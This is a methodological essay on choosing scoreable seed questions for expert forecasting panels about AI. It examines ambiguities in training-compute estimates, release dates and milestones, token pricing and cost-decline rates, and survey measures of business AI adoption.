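Each GPT model up to GPT-4.5 took more training compute than the one before. Epoch argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 very likely broke this pattern and took less than GPT-4.5. Its explanation is that new reinforcement learning methods let OpenAI reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, and that applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too many experiments when OpenAI was under pressure from competitors.

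The argument is plausible, but it relies on spending, timing and the economics of training, not on a compute figure for GPT-5. Epoch's cost figures for GPT-4.5 are also loose. Epoch uses $200 million for the model's pre-training as an illustration, but says in a footnote that it expects the model's cost to be only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million. The claim concerns only the final run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if experiments are counted.

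Extrapolating the trend from earlier models would have greatly overestimated GPT-5's training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to keep up with earlier generations. A commenter on a prediction market about GPT-5's compute also estimated about 10²⁷, by extending the trend from Epoch's estimate for Grok-3. If GPT-4.5 took 2.6 × 10²⁶ and GPT-5 took less, both figures are at least about four times what GPT-5 used.

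Little is publicly known about the training compute of closed models released in 2026. Epoch's list in late November contained no model from that year, and its newest entries dated from mid-2025. The list also lacks GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so nobody can use it to check Epoch's prediction that "GPT-6" would take more compute than GPT-4.5. In September 2026, Epoch still named Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest run of September 2026 at around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. There isn't enough public evidence to tell whether growth slowed or developers just stopped releasing the details outsiders need to estimate compute.

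Counts of large models have the same weakness. In May 2025 Epoch projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. In its published figures, three models are above that level (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4), but this mainly counts models whose training compute outsiders managed to estimate.

### The true compute or Epoch's estimate?

Experts can be asked how much compute a developer used to train a closed model, or what figure Epoch has published for it. Nobody outside the company can score answers to the first question. The second has a definite answer, but it partly tests whether an expert has read Epoch's database or can guess how Epoch reasons.

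Suppose an engineer who worked on GPT-4.5 gives 1.5, 2.5 and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for its training compute, and that these are excellent estimates. Epoch lists 6.4 × 10²⁵, so if that figure is used as the correct answer, it falls below her 5% quantile. A colleague who knows nothing about the training run but remembers Epoch's figure gives a narrow range around it. The classical model would give him the higher weight.

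Epoch's grades can be used to estimate roughly how often this would happen. Suppose an expert is perfectly calibrated about the true compute, and her 90% range extends a factor of three either side of her median. Suppose also that Epoch's errors are independent of hers and normally distributed on a log scale, with the widths stated in its grades. The true figure would fall outside her range 10% of the time, but Epoch's figure would fall outside it about 24% of the time for a Confident entry, 48% for a Likely one and 62% for a Speculative one. An analyst who treated Epoch's figures as exact would wrongly conclude that she was overconfident.

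The assumption of independence favors insiders over other experts. Most outside experts have read the same leaks, announcements and benchmark tables as Epoch, so their errors will tend to resemble Epoch's. They would score better against Epoch's figure than against the truth, and someone with inside knowledge would score worse. Epoch also inferred some compute figures from benchmark scores, so seed questions about those figures are not independent of questions about the scores.

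The prediction market *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* was to resolve on OpenAI's own number or, failing that, on the first credible estimate in a public database. This rule lets the market settle without a figure from OpenAI and specifies which version of an estimate counts. But it also meant that traders didn't know whether they were betting on OpenAI's own figure or on an analyst's first guess. One trader also pointed out that the answer ranges overlapped, so 2 × 10²⁶ would have fallen into two of them.

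Epoch has questioned its own staff in a similar way. In March 2025, 13 of them gave a median and a 10th-to-90th percentile range for how many models in 2027 would have training compute close to that of the largest run. Unless developers start publishing their compute figures, the only answers available in 2027 will be estimates, many of them from Epoch.

Models whose developers publish parameter counts and token counts make much better seed questions. A careful outsider's estimate of their training compute differs from the true figure by a few percent, too little to move the answer across most experts' quantiles. The question should specify pre-training only, state how to count operations and say whether the model uses all its parameters for each token. Many experts will remember or be able to work out the total for Llama 3.1 405B, so a less famous model is a better choice. An analyst can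 also ask about an open model shortly before its technical report comes out, although some reports leave out the number of tokens. For a closed model, the question should ask for Epoch's estimate by name and date, and disclose its grade and method so experts can widen their ranges to allow for Epoch's error.

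## When was a model released or a milestone reached?

Developers announce a model's release even when they keep its training compute secret, but release dates can make ambiguous seed questions because "release" can mean several events, sometimes months apart. Milestones, such as the first time an AI system beat professional poker players, are even harder to use, because people disagree about whether some of them have happened.

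### What "release" can mean

A developer may announce a model, give a few partners access, open a preview to the public, and only later declare the model generally available, meaning finished and open to every customer. Customers may use the model through an app or an API, which lets other software use it. Some developers also publish the weights (parameters), so anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

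| Model | Earlier event | Later event | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Experimental version, 29 September 2025 | Release, 1 December 2025 | 63 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Preview, 24 April 2026 | General availability, 13 August 2026 | 111 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Preview, late June 2026 | Public release, 9 July 2026 | About two weeks |
| Mistral Large 4 | API preview, 6 October 2026 | Weights, 29 October 2026 | 23 days |

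The DeepSeek dates come from the Chinese developer's own release list (DeepSeek, 2026). Suppose an analyst asks an expert when DeepSeek released V4 Pro, and her quantiles are 1 May, 10 July and 20 August. The April date falls in her lowest bin and the August date in her third.

The preview and the final version were also very different models. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, V4 Pro scored 62.7 at general release and 12.8 as a preview, according to company figures in Qazinform's *DeepSeek rolls out V4 Pro with advanced AI agents*. DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash had beaten the preview in several independent tests, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). DeepSeek kept the model's name in its API when it replaced the preview, so the same request could reach a different model before and after 13 August. Questions about V4 Pro's abilities therefore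 need a date, just as questions about its release do.

Mistral, a French developer, released its largest model in even more stages. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* lists a public preview through the API, a private API for selected security partners, the publication of the weights, and a later switch that would make the model the default in Mistral's own products. Here too the model changed between stages. Mistral said at the preview that training was "still in flight", according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. The published weights include three more weeks of reinforcement learning, according to a Russian news report, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

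Sources disagree on whether Mistral released the weights on schedule. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models from China* and Journal du Net both gave 27 October as the planned date, which would make the weights two days late, but news.at's *Mistral Large 4* says Mistral had promised them by the end of the month and kept its promise. A question about the "open-source release" would be worse, because anyone who wants to offer the model as a service needs a separate commercial agreement. news.at points out that this is not a conventional open-source licence, so a strict reader could say that no open-source release has taken place.

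Even a precisely defined event can have two dates. DeepSeek dates V4 Pro's general release to Thursday 13 August, while Global Times' *DeepSeek launches V4-Pro model with stronger AI agent capabilities* puts it late on Wednesday. DeepSeek's new prices took effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August, which was already 17 August in Beijing. DeepSeek's V3-0324 model has 24 March in its name but is dated 25 March in the release list. A one-day difference hardly matters when an expert's range covers several months, but it could matter if the question is about the gap between two events a week apart.

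Release counts and the intervals between releases also depend on what counts as a release. DeepSeek lists seven model releases for 2025, but an analyst who leaves out updated versions and the experimental one would count only three (R1, V3.1 and V3.2). The interval between V3.2 and V4 was 144 days if it ends at the V4 preview, and 255 days if it ends at the general release of V4 Pro.

### Dates that a database fills in

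A database needs one date per model, so its editors have to choose which event to date. An older guide from Epoch AI, last edited in February 2024, defines the "publication date" as the date of a model's publication, announcement or release. Under that rule, V4 Pro could be dated to either April or August.

Under the guide's rule for incomplete dates, the editors also enter the 15th if they know only the month, and 1 July if they know only the year. These placeholders are sensible for a chart that covers decades, but they can make poor answers to seed questions. If models come out evenly over time, the 15th is wrong by about a week on average, and 1 July by about three months. Two models released on 1 and 30 April would appear to share a release date if the editors knew only the month.

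Placeholder dates also distort counts. Models with an unknown month are dated 1 July, so they all count towards the second half of the year. A count of models released between July and September could therefore include some released in February. It is safest to take the date from the developer's own announcement and use the database only to find that announcement.

### Did it happen?

People dispute release dates because "release" can refer to several different events. They can also agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether any of it counts as reaching a milestone.

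In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about the future of AI. One part covered 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school history essay. For each task, researchers estimated how many years it would take to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

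In February 2023 an analyst rescored these forecasts, judging that AI had done ten of the tasks and not the other 22. The analyst's 90% range for the number done was 7 to 15. The researchers' median answers implied about nine. To score them, the analyst used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probabilities and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given for task i, and oᵢ is 1 if AI did the task and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Picking at random among 10%, 50% and 90% gives 0.36 on average. The analyst rounded the panel's probabilities down to the nearest of the three stated values, so a task with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten counted as 10%.

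The panel's score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 after readers objected to some of the rulings and the analyst changed two of them. The analyst changed beating the best human players at the video game StarCraft from done to not done, because DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of players but not the champions. Explaining an AI's moves in a computer game went from not done to done after the analyst played Scrabble with ChatGPT and found its explanations good.

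The StarCraft ruling did not change the panel's score, because the panel had given that task a 50% chance, which adds a squared error of 0.25 whether it happened or not. The panel had given the explanation task only a 10% chance, so the new ruling, which rests on a game of Scrabble, raised the squared error from 0.01 to 0.81. Averaged over 32 tasks, that increase is 0.025, which accounts for the whole change in the panel's score.

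Readers also disputed four other tasks to which the panel had given 10%. The last column of this table shows how far the opposite ruling would move the score:

| Task | Analyst's ruling | Objection | Change if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain moves in a game | Done | The first ruling was "not done" | −0.025 |
| Write quicksort-style Python code | Done | The model had seen such code in training | −0.025 |
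| Transcribe accented speech in noise | Done | It seemed worse than a typical person on a noisy sample | −0.025 |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person | Not done | ChatGPT did well in quick tests | +0.025 |
| Write a high-marking history essay | Not done | This seemed a typical use of ChatGPT | +0.025 |

The panel would score about 0.14 if every ruling in the table went in its favour and about 0.26 if they all went against it, which is slightly worse than saying 50% each time. The analyst calculated that the panel would have scored 0.24 if it had expected everything 1.2 times sooner. The difference from 0.21 is about as large as the effect of one ruling, so the scoring can't really show whether the panel was too cautious.

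The word "feasible" causes a further problem. The panel expected AI to beat the best human players at Angry Birds within a few years, and by early 2023 nobody had shown that it could. The analyst attributed this mostly to a lack of interest among leading laboratories. Under the survey's definition, a task that a laboratory could do but hasn't tried counts as feasible, but public records can't confirm it. The analyst counted only published achievements, which was practical, although the researchers had forecast when tasks would become feasible.

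### Experts who put the past in the future

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, including some tasks that AI had arguably already done, so it accidentally tested what researchers knew about their own field. According to Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a program called Pluribus had beaten professional poker players, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019, and three judges agreed that this met the survey's poker milestone. The median answer in 2022 was that AI would reach it in 2027. Researchers also expected AI to group unfamiliar objects in images and write Python sorting code in 2025, though Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

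Some respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something that had already happened, though a few did answer zero years. Alexander therefore looked at five tasks that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. The median answers were four, five, five, nine and ten years. By the survey's definition these tasks were already feasible, since a leading laboratory managed them within a year. The assumption can't explain these answers, because nobody had publicly done the tasks when the survey ran.

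Alexander counts nine milestones that came early and none that came on time or late, which makes the forecasts look somewhat worse than they were. He was writing in 2023, and the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. Eight of the nine arrived before the date by which the panel gave them a 10% chance of arriving, which is better evidence that the forecasts were too late. If those dates had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever arrive that early. But one product accounts for five of the nine, so they are far from independent.

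Alexander's grading also shows how hard it is to give milestones fixed answers. He counts the history essay as done in 2023, but the rescoring does not. His own tables are inconsistent too. He marks 11 tasks as done in the one for the 2016 survey and nine in the one for the 2022 survey, which leaves out speech transcription and the reconstruction of a 3D scene from video.

Using these tasks as seed questions would test the researchers partly on their knowledge of recent results and partly on whether they read the wording as the judges did. The poker question is the fairest, because Pluribus's win was a specific public event and all three judges agreed on it. The answer still depends on accepting a match against professionals as proof that a program could win the tournament.

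### Who certifies the result

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The score was enough for a gold medal, but three former medallists had graded the proofs for OpenAI, not the olympiad's official coordinators. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model, and the coordinators had graded its proofs.

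AI reached the gold-medal standard on 19 July if a developer's own grading counts, and on 21 July if the organisers have to certify the score. The date is later still if only publicly available models count. The choice would barely affect a question that asks for the year. It would matter much more for a question about which company was first, but that couldn't be a seed question.

### How often do questions fail?

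Professional question writers don't always manage to settle such matters in advance. Forecasting platforms sometimes annul a question, cancelling it without scoring anyone, because the wording turned out to be ambiguous or the data never appeared. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical annulment rate at Metaculus, a leading platform, at about 8%, without citing a source. They also say that carefully edited questions often face disputes, but give no rate.

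Bosse and colleagues built a system that uses language models to write forecasting questions and later decide the answers. A human forecaster checked 100 of its 1,499 questions and found that three should be annulled. From this they estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.4%, and conclude that their system does better than Metaculus. The evidence for that is weak, because the interval includes Metaculus's rate of 8%. A US government shutdown had stopped the data series needed for one of the three annulled questions, and the sources specified for the other two didn't publish the necessary figure.

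The sample had no category for AI, so these rates are only a rough guide to questions about AI progress. Questions about milestones may well be worse. Bosse and colleagues found that some of the hardest questions to settle required proof that an obscure event had not happened, and any question about the first time AI did something requires proof that no AI had done it earlier.

If 8% of questions about future events are annulled, and the failures are independent, a panel with ten such seed questions has a 57% chance of losing at least one. At an annulment rate of 3.9%, the chance is still about a third. Questions about past events avoid most of this risk because the analyst can check that the answer exists before the interview.

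### Wordings that fix one date

A question about a release should name the event, the version and the source of the date. It should also ask for a number of days, so that experts can give quantiles. For example:

- "According to the release list in DeepSeek's API documentation, how many days passed between the V4 preview and the general release of V4-Pro?" The answer is 111.
- "How many days after Mistral opened the public API preview of Mistral Large 4 could anyone download the weights from Hugging Face?" The answer is 23.
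- "How many days after 30 June 2025 did a company first announce a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad that the olympiad's own coordinators had certified?" The answer is 21.

For a future release, the question also needs a time zone and a rule for what happens if the developer changes the model's name or never publishes the weights. A planned date is not a reliable answer, as Mistral's two missed days show.

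A question about a milestone should ask when somebody publicly did something, not when it became feasible, and should say who decides whether the result counts. Answers also depend on the question's format. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave a median of ten years when asked when there would be an even chance of AI writing a top-forty song, but gave 27.5% when asked for the probability within ten years. The classical model needs dates at fixed probabilities, so the analyst should ask for those directly rather than convert them from probabilities for fixed dates.

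## What does it cost to run an AI model?

The most certain fact about a model's cost is its list price, which the seller publishes per million tokens. Sellers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. On 27 September 2026, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The date matters because newer versions can soon follow, and Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November.

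Outsiders can collect list prices accurately. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) checked 40 of the prices in his data by hand against their source pages, and all 40 matched. It is much harder to find out what customers actually pay.

### From the list price to the bill

OpenAI multiplies the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adds the results:

cost = (new input × rate + cached input × rate + output × rate) / 1,000,000

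Cached input is text that the company has recently processed and stored. An agent usually sends its whole history again at every step, so most of its input can come from the cache, at a tenth of the normal rate. The same list has many other rates for Astra:

| Type of use | Input, per million | Output, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $10.00 | $50.00 |
| Standard, very long prompt | $20.00 | $75.00 |
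| Half-price processing, for work that can wait | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Fast mode | $20.00 | $100.00 |
| Standard, reading from the cache | $1.00 | |
| Standard, writing to the cache | $12.50 | |

A prompt longer than 272,000 tokens counts as very long. Depending on how these options are combined, a million input tokens can cost from $0.50 (cached, at half price) to $50 (written to the cache from a very long prompt in fast mode).

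Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the same standard prices as Astra. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the companies now compete on the other rates. Temporary discounts make prices more confusing. OpenAI's September price for GPT-5.6 Sol, $4 and $20, was a promotion guaranteed only until 21 November. Zhu found one newly launched model at three prices at once: the developer's discounted price, a different price on a site that lists developers' prices, and a third from companies that host the model themselves. Large customers also negotiate private discounts, so outsiders can't score a question about what those customers pay.

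Even at list prices, which of two models is cheaper can depend on the job. In September GPT-6 Sol cost $2 for input and $10 for output, while the older GPT-5.3-Codex cost $1.75 and $14. Codex is cheaper to read with and Sol is cheaper to write with. If a job has r input tokens for every output token, the two cost the same when

2r + 10 = 1.75r + 14, so r = 16

| Job | Input tokens | Output tokens | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.3-Codex |
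|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a long report from short notes | 10,000 | 5,000 | $0.070 | $0.088 |
| Find a fault in a large program | 200,000 | 5,000 | $0.450 | $0.420 |
| The same, with 95% of the input cached | 200,000 | 5,000 | $0.113 | $0.121 |

Codex is cheaper for the second job because that job has 40 input tokens for each output token. Caching makes Sol cheaper again, even if its new input is billed at the higher rate for writing to the cache, because cached input costs so little that the total depends mostly on output.

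Analysts often quote a blended price based on a fixed mix, usually three parts input to one part output. At that ratio Sol costs $4.00 and Codex $4.81, so a question about blended prices would leave out the case in which Codex is cheaper. Few real jobs have exactly that ratio, and agents use much more input relative to output. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), input made up 69 to 91% of the cost of coding agents' runs.

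### How many tokens a job takes

The same text can come to a different number of tokens with different models, because each developer's tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens) splits text differently. If one model's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens than another's from the same document, reading the document with that model costs 20% more at the same list price.

Reasoning models also write hidden reasoning tokens, which sellers usually charge for as output. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that these tokens made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated text in benchmark runs with reasoning switched on. At that share, a 500-token answer from GPT-6 Sol uses about 9,400 output tokens and costs 9.4 cents, compared with half a cent for the visible text alone. Hidden reasoning is a smaller share of the cost for agents, whose bills are mostly for input. It was at most 15% of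 the cost in the coding runs.

The cost depends on the reasoning effort the customer chooses. On Terminal-Bench tasks that a model solved at every setting, raising the effort from low to extra-high multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On DeepSWE, the factors were 4.2 and 5.2. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that agents did not solve measurably more tasks at maximum effort than at high effort, but cost 1.62 times as much on the tasks they solved at both.

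The per-task price, the cost of one completed job, reflects all of this. It can differ widely between models with the same list prices. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, Gemini 4 Carbon wrote about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token.

The cost per task also depends on which tasks are measured. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, argues that this cost has risen because new models finish longer tasks. It estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't increased. So the cost per task can rise while the cost per hour of human work replaced stays flat.

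### The price of a fixed level of performance

List prices of flagship models are a poor measure of whether AI is getting cheaper, because the models also get better. OpenAI's *API Pricing* listed GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens in June 2026. By September, input prices for OpenAI's flagship models ranged from $0.10 for GPT-6 Luna to $10 for Astra, so the flagship input price had either fallen by 98% or doubled, depending on which model is compared.

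A capability-normalized price holds performance fixed instead. Epoch AI computes it in three steps. It chooses a benchmark and a score, finds the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date, and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the price:

ln P(t) = a − b × t

With t in years, the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. One example is Epoch's data on the price of matching GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The prices are per million tokens, averaged over three input tokens for every output token.

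| Date | Cheapest model so far | Price | Fitted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 | $10.01 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | $4.84 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | $0.75 | $0.76 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.31 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | $0.19 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 | $0.11 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | $0.06 |

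The price fell from $20 to $0.07 in 22 months, a factor of 286. The fitted line has b ≈ 2.77, so the price fell by a factor of about 16 per year. A line through only the first and last prices would give a factor of 21 per year.

Much of the price drop came in the first three months, when OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with a model at a tenth of the price. Epoch also fitted a line for GPT-3.5 Turbo's slightly higher score, 68%. At that level, the list of cheapest models is the same except that it lacks the $20 row, and the rate of decline drops to about 9 times a year. An expert would need to know which of these nearly identical levels the question was about.

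The fastest price declines in Epoch's data come from short periods. The lowest price for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell about 63-fold between May and December 2024, from $7.50 to $0.12. The fitted line extrapolates this to an annual rate of nearly 900-fold, though nobody observed a price fall that much.

Dates in price data can also be misleading. Epoch's table lists Claude 2 under August 2024, more than a year after Anthropic released it, so that is probably when somebody collected the price.

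### Why the published rates disagree

| Estimate | What it prices | Data | Times cheaper per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-3.5's MMLU score | Cheapest tokens | 2022 to 2024 | 16 |
| Epoch AI, median over all levels | Cheapest tokens | 2021 to early 2025 | 50 |
| Epoch AI, median, recent data only | Cheapest tokens | From January 2024 | 200 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to reach a level | Since 2023 | 13 |
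| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a fixed score | Up to 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Zhu, per token | Tokens across the market, at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Zhu, per task | Completed tasks, at equal capability | Up to July 2026 | No clear trend |

Epoch's median of 50 covers 21 combinations of benchmark and score, with values from 9 to 900. Using only data from January 2024 onwards, the median rises to 200. The later data mostly cover recent, high scores, where the first model to reach the score was expensive and cheap competitors appeared within months. Epoch cautions that the fastest declines may not last.

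These rates are for tokens, and a reasoning model with a low price per token may need far more tokens to reach the same score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the price of running a whole benchmark, which includes the extra tokens, and finds that the price of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It also finds that the cost of running the leading models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. Ben Cottier of Epoch explains in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that reasoning models do better the more one spends on them, so testing the best performance gets more expensive even as any level already reached gets cheaper.

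In September 2026, Epoch AI published a newer estimate that the cost of reaching a given performance falls 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, it uses the cheapest option across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. The new estimate is much closer to Gundlach and colleagues' result than to Epoch's earlier median. An expert who remembers "50 times a year" from Epoch is recalling an older study that used a different unit.

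Zhu's rate is lower mainly because it isn't about the cheapest model. He fits a regression to the list prices of many models:

ln(price) = α + β × capability + effect of the month

The regression uses a capability score from 64 benchmarks, and its month effects show how prices changed for models of equal capability. It includes the many models that customers keep using after they are no longer the cheapest for their level. At equal capability, the logarithm of price fell by 0.51 a year, which means prices fell by about 40%. Prices of individual models that stayed on sale fell by only about 7% a year, because sellers usually leave an old model's price alone and launch a better one at a similar price.

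Other studies that look beyond the cheapest option also find slower declines. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, which means they fall by factors of about 1.9 and 1.6 a year. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?* found much smaller declines among models with open licences than among all models, so the measured decline also depends on which sellers are included.

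Zhu's own rate ranges from about 29% to 59% a year, depending on how he treats measurement error and whether he includes six benchmarks that models may have seen in training. Removing those benchmarks hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the distances between them, which the regression depends on. Starting one month later lowers the main estimate from 40% to 35%.

Zhu withdrew his finding about the price of a completed task in the paper's November revision. The first version, with data to August 2026, reported that this price had stopped falling and had perhaps begun to rise, although a longer regression window showed it falling. In the revision, the price more than doubles each year with a 7-month window and falls by 38% a year with a 13-month window, but both intervals include zero. Zhu measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, and applied that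 figure to all earlier months, so the data can't show whether a model used more tokens over time.

The same revision lowered the per-token rate from 0.73 to 0.51, because most of the apparent fall in August came from switching to a different source of prices. A seed question based on the first version would have had the wrong answer within three months.

*Razavi-Bench* has the same problem on a smaller scale. The median cost of a fully correct answer fell from $0.052 with models from before 2026 to $0.039 with models since July, because cheaper models now get the questions right. But for a given question, the cost of a correct answer rose, because answer length grew faster than token prices fell.

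Suppose an analyst asks an expert how many times cheaper AI becomes each year at a fixed level of performance, and she gives 5, 15 and 60 as her quantiles. Zhu's estimate of 1.7 falls in her lowest bin, Epoch's 13 in the second, its median of 50 in the third and the 200 in the top one. Her score would depend on which estimate the analyst used as the correct answer.

### Price questions with one answer

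A question about a list price has one answer if it names the model, the seller, the day, the type of processing and the length of the prompt. For example, OpenAI charged $14 per million output tokens for GPT-5.3-Codex on 27 September 2026, for standard processing of short prompts. But people who buy access every day know such prices by heart. Prices also tend to be round numbers, so an expert's quantile can equal the answer. Asking about both input and output prices may amount to asking one question, since output costs exactly five times as much as input for all three GPT-6 models.

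Asking what a described job would cost at that day's list prices avoids round numbers and tests whether the expert understands how the rates combine. But if the question gives the rates, it tests only arithmetic.

Questions about the price of a given level of AI capability work better when they ask about the data rather than the rate of decline. For example, the answer to "In Epoch's table, what was the lowest blended price in October 2024 for a model that matched GPT-3.5's score on MMLU?" is $0.07, regardless of how a trend line is fitted. The 286-fold drop since November 2022 doesn't depend on the fit either. A question about the annual rate has to name the study and explain its method, and even then it partly tests whether the expert has read the study.

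Questions about token use are probably a better test of practical experience. An expert who works with these models should know roughly how many times more a coding task costs at extra-high effort than at low effort, and few people will remember the published figure. The question must name the model and the benchmark, because for Claude Sonnet 5 the answer is 3.0 on Terminal-Bench and 5.2 on DeepSWE.

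## How much are AI products used and paid for?

A price shows what one customer pays for a given amount of AI, but not how many customers there are or how much money the developers take in. Figures on how many businesses use AI come from surveys, while user and revenue figures come almost entirely from the developers themselves.

### One survey, two questions

The US Census Bureau runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks, asking a nationally representative sample of nonfarm businesses with employees about their activity. The survey has included a question about whether they use AI since September 2023, and its wording has changed once.

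Until 17 November 2025, the bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services" in the past two weeks. It now asks about AI used "in any business function", also in the past two weeks.

| Date | Question | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Goods or services | 3.8% |
| Early 2024 | Goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Goods or services | 10% |
| Late 2025 | Any business function | 18% |
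| Early May 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | About 22% |

The first figure comes from the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), and the May 2026 figure from its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, gives the figures for early 2024 and September 2025. The July figure comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

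The new wording accounts for roughly seven of the eight points in the jump from 10% to 18%. On the old question, the share had risen by about 0.27 percentage points a month since early 2024, so it would have been about 11% by December 2025. Measured within each wording, adoption since 2023 grew by a factor of 2.6 and then 1.2, or about 3.2 altogether. Comparing 3.8% directly with 22% would overstate this as almost sixfold growth. Dror Poleg, who charts the survey on his website, draws the two wordings as separate series for this reason.

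The old wording missed a lot of AI use. For example, Goldschlag says a business that used AI only in customer service might reasonably have answered no. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that a software company may not think of itself as producing "goods or services". Ramp sells payment and expense software to businesses, but the Census Bureau gave much the same reasons when it changed the question.

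Each figure also has a sampling error, because the bureau surveys only a sample of businesses. If 10,000 businesses answer in one round and 19.8% say yes, the formula for the standard error of a benchmark score gives 0.4 points, so the true share would probably be within 0.8 points of 19.8%. The real error is somewhat larger, because the bureau weights some answers more than others. A rise from 18% to 22% is much larger than this error, but a change of half a point between two rounds could easily be noise. Shares for single industries are less certain because they are based on fewer answers. With 300 answers, a share near 40% has a standard error of 2.8 points.

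The Census Bureau puts AI use in May 2026 at 39.7% in the information sector and 33.9% in finance and insurance, with no statistically significant change in either since December. Someone who knows only the national series would probably expect both to have risen. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) plots the survey's estimates with 95% confidence intervals, which an analyst should check before using a single industry's figure as a seed.

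### Counting firms or counting workers

The national rate gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. Most businesses are small, and small ones use AI less. In the spring of 2026, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer. Weighting each firm by its number of employees would therefore give a higher rate. Here is an invented economy of 1,000 firms, in which only the 37% is a real figure:

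| Employees per firm | Firms | Workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 900 | 4,500 | 18% |
| 50 | 90 | 4,500 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 37% |

The adoption rate is 18.8% weighted by firm and 29.7% weighted by employment. The second rate is higher because the ten large firms have more than half the workers. Both rates count a firm as a user even if only one employee uses AI, and the employment-weighted rate then counts its whole staff. The share of workers who use AI is therefore a third figure. A question about "AI adoption in American business" could mean any of the three.

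Surveys by consultancies give much higher figures. In McKinsey's 2025 annual AI survey, 88% of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. The question was worded almost the same as the Census Bureau's new one, but the result was almost five times as high. McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries, more than a third of whom worked in organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, and weighted their answers by each country's share of the world economy.

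Company size explains only part of the gap, because the Census Bureau found 37% even among firms with at least 250 employees. The rest probably comes from who answers and what they count. People who choose to fill in a long survey about AI are likely to work where it is used, and McKinsey didn't limit its question to the past two weeks. An expert who spends her time with large technology companies may find 88% believable and think 20% is far too low, though both can be accurate for the people asked.

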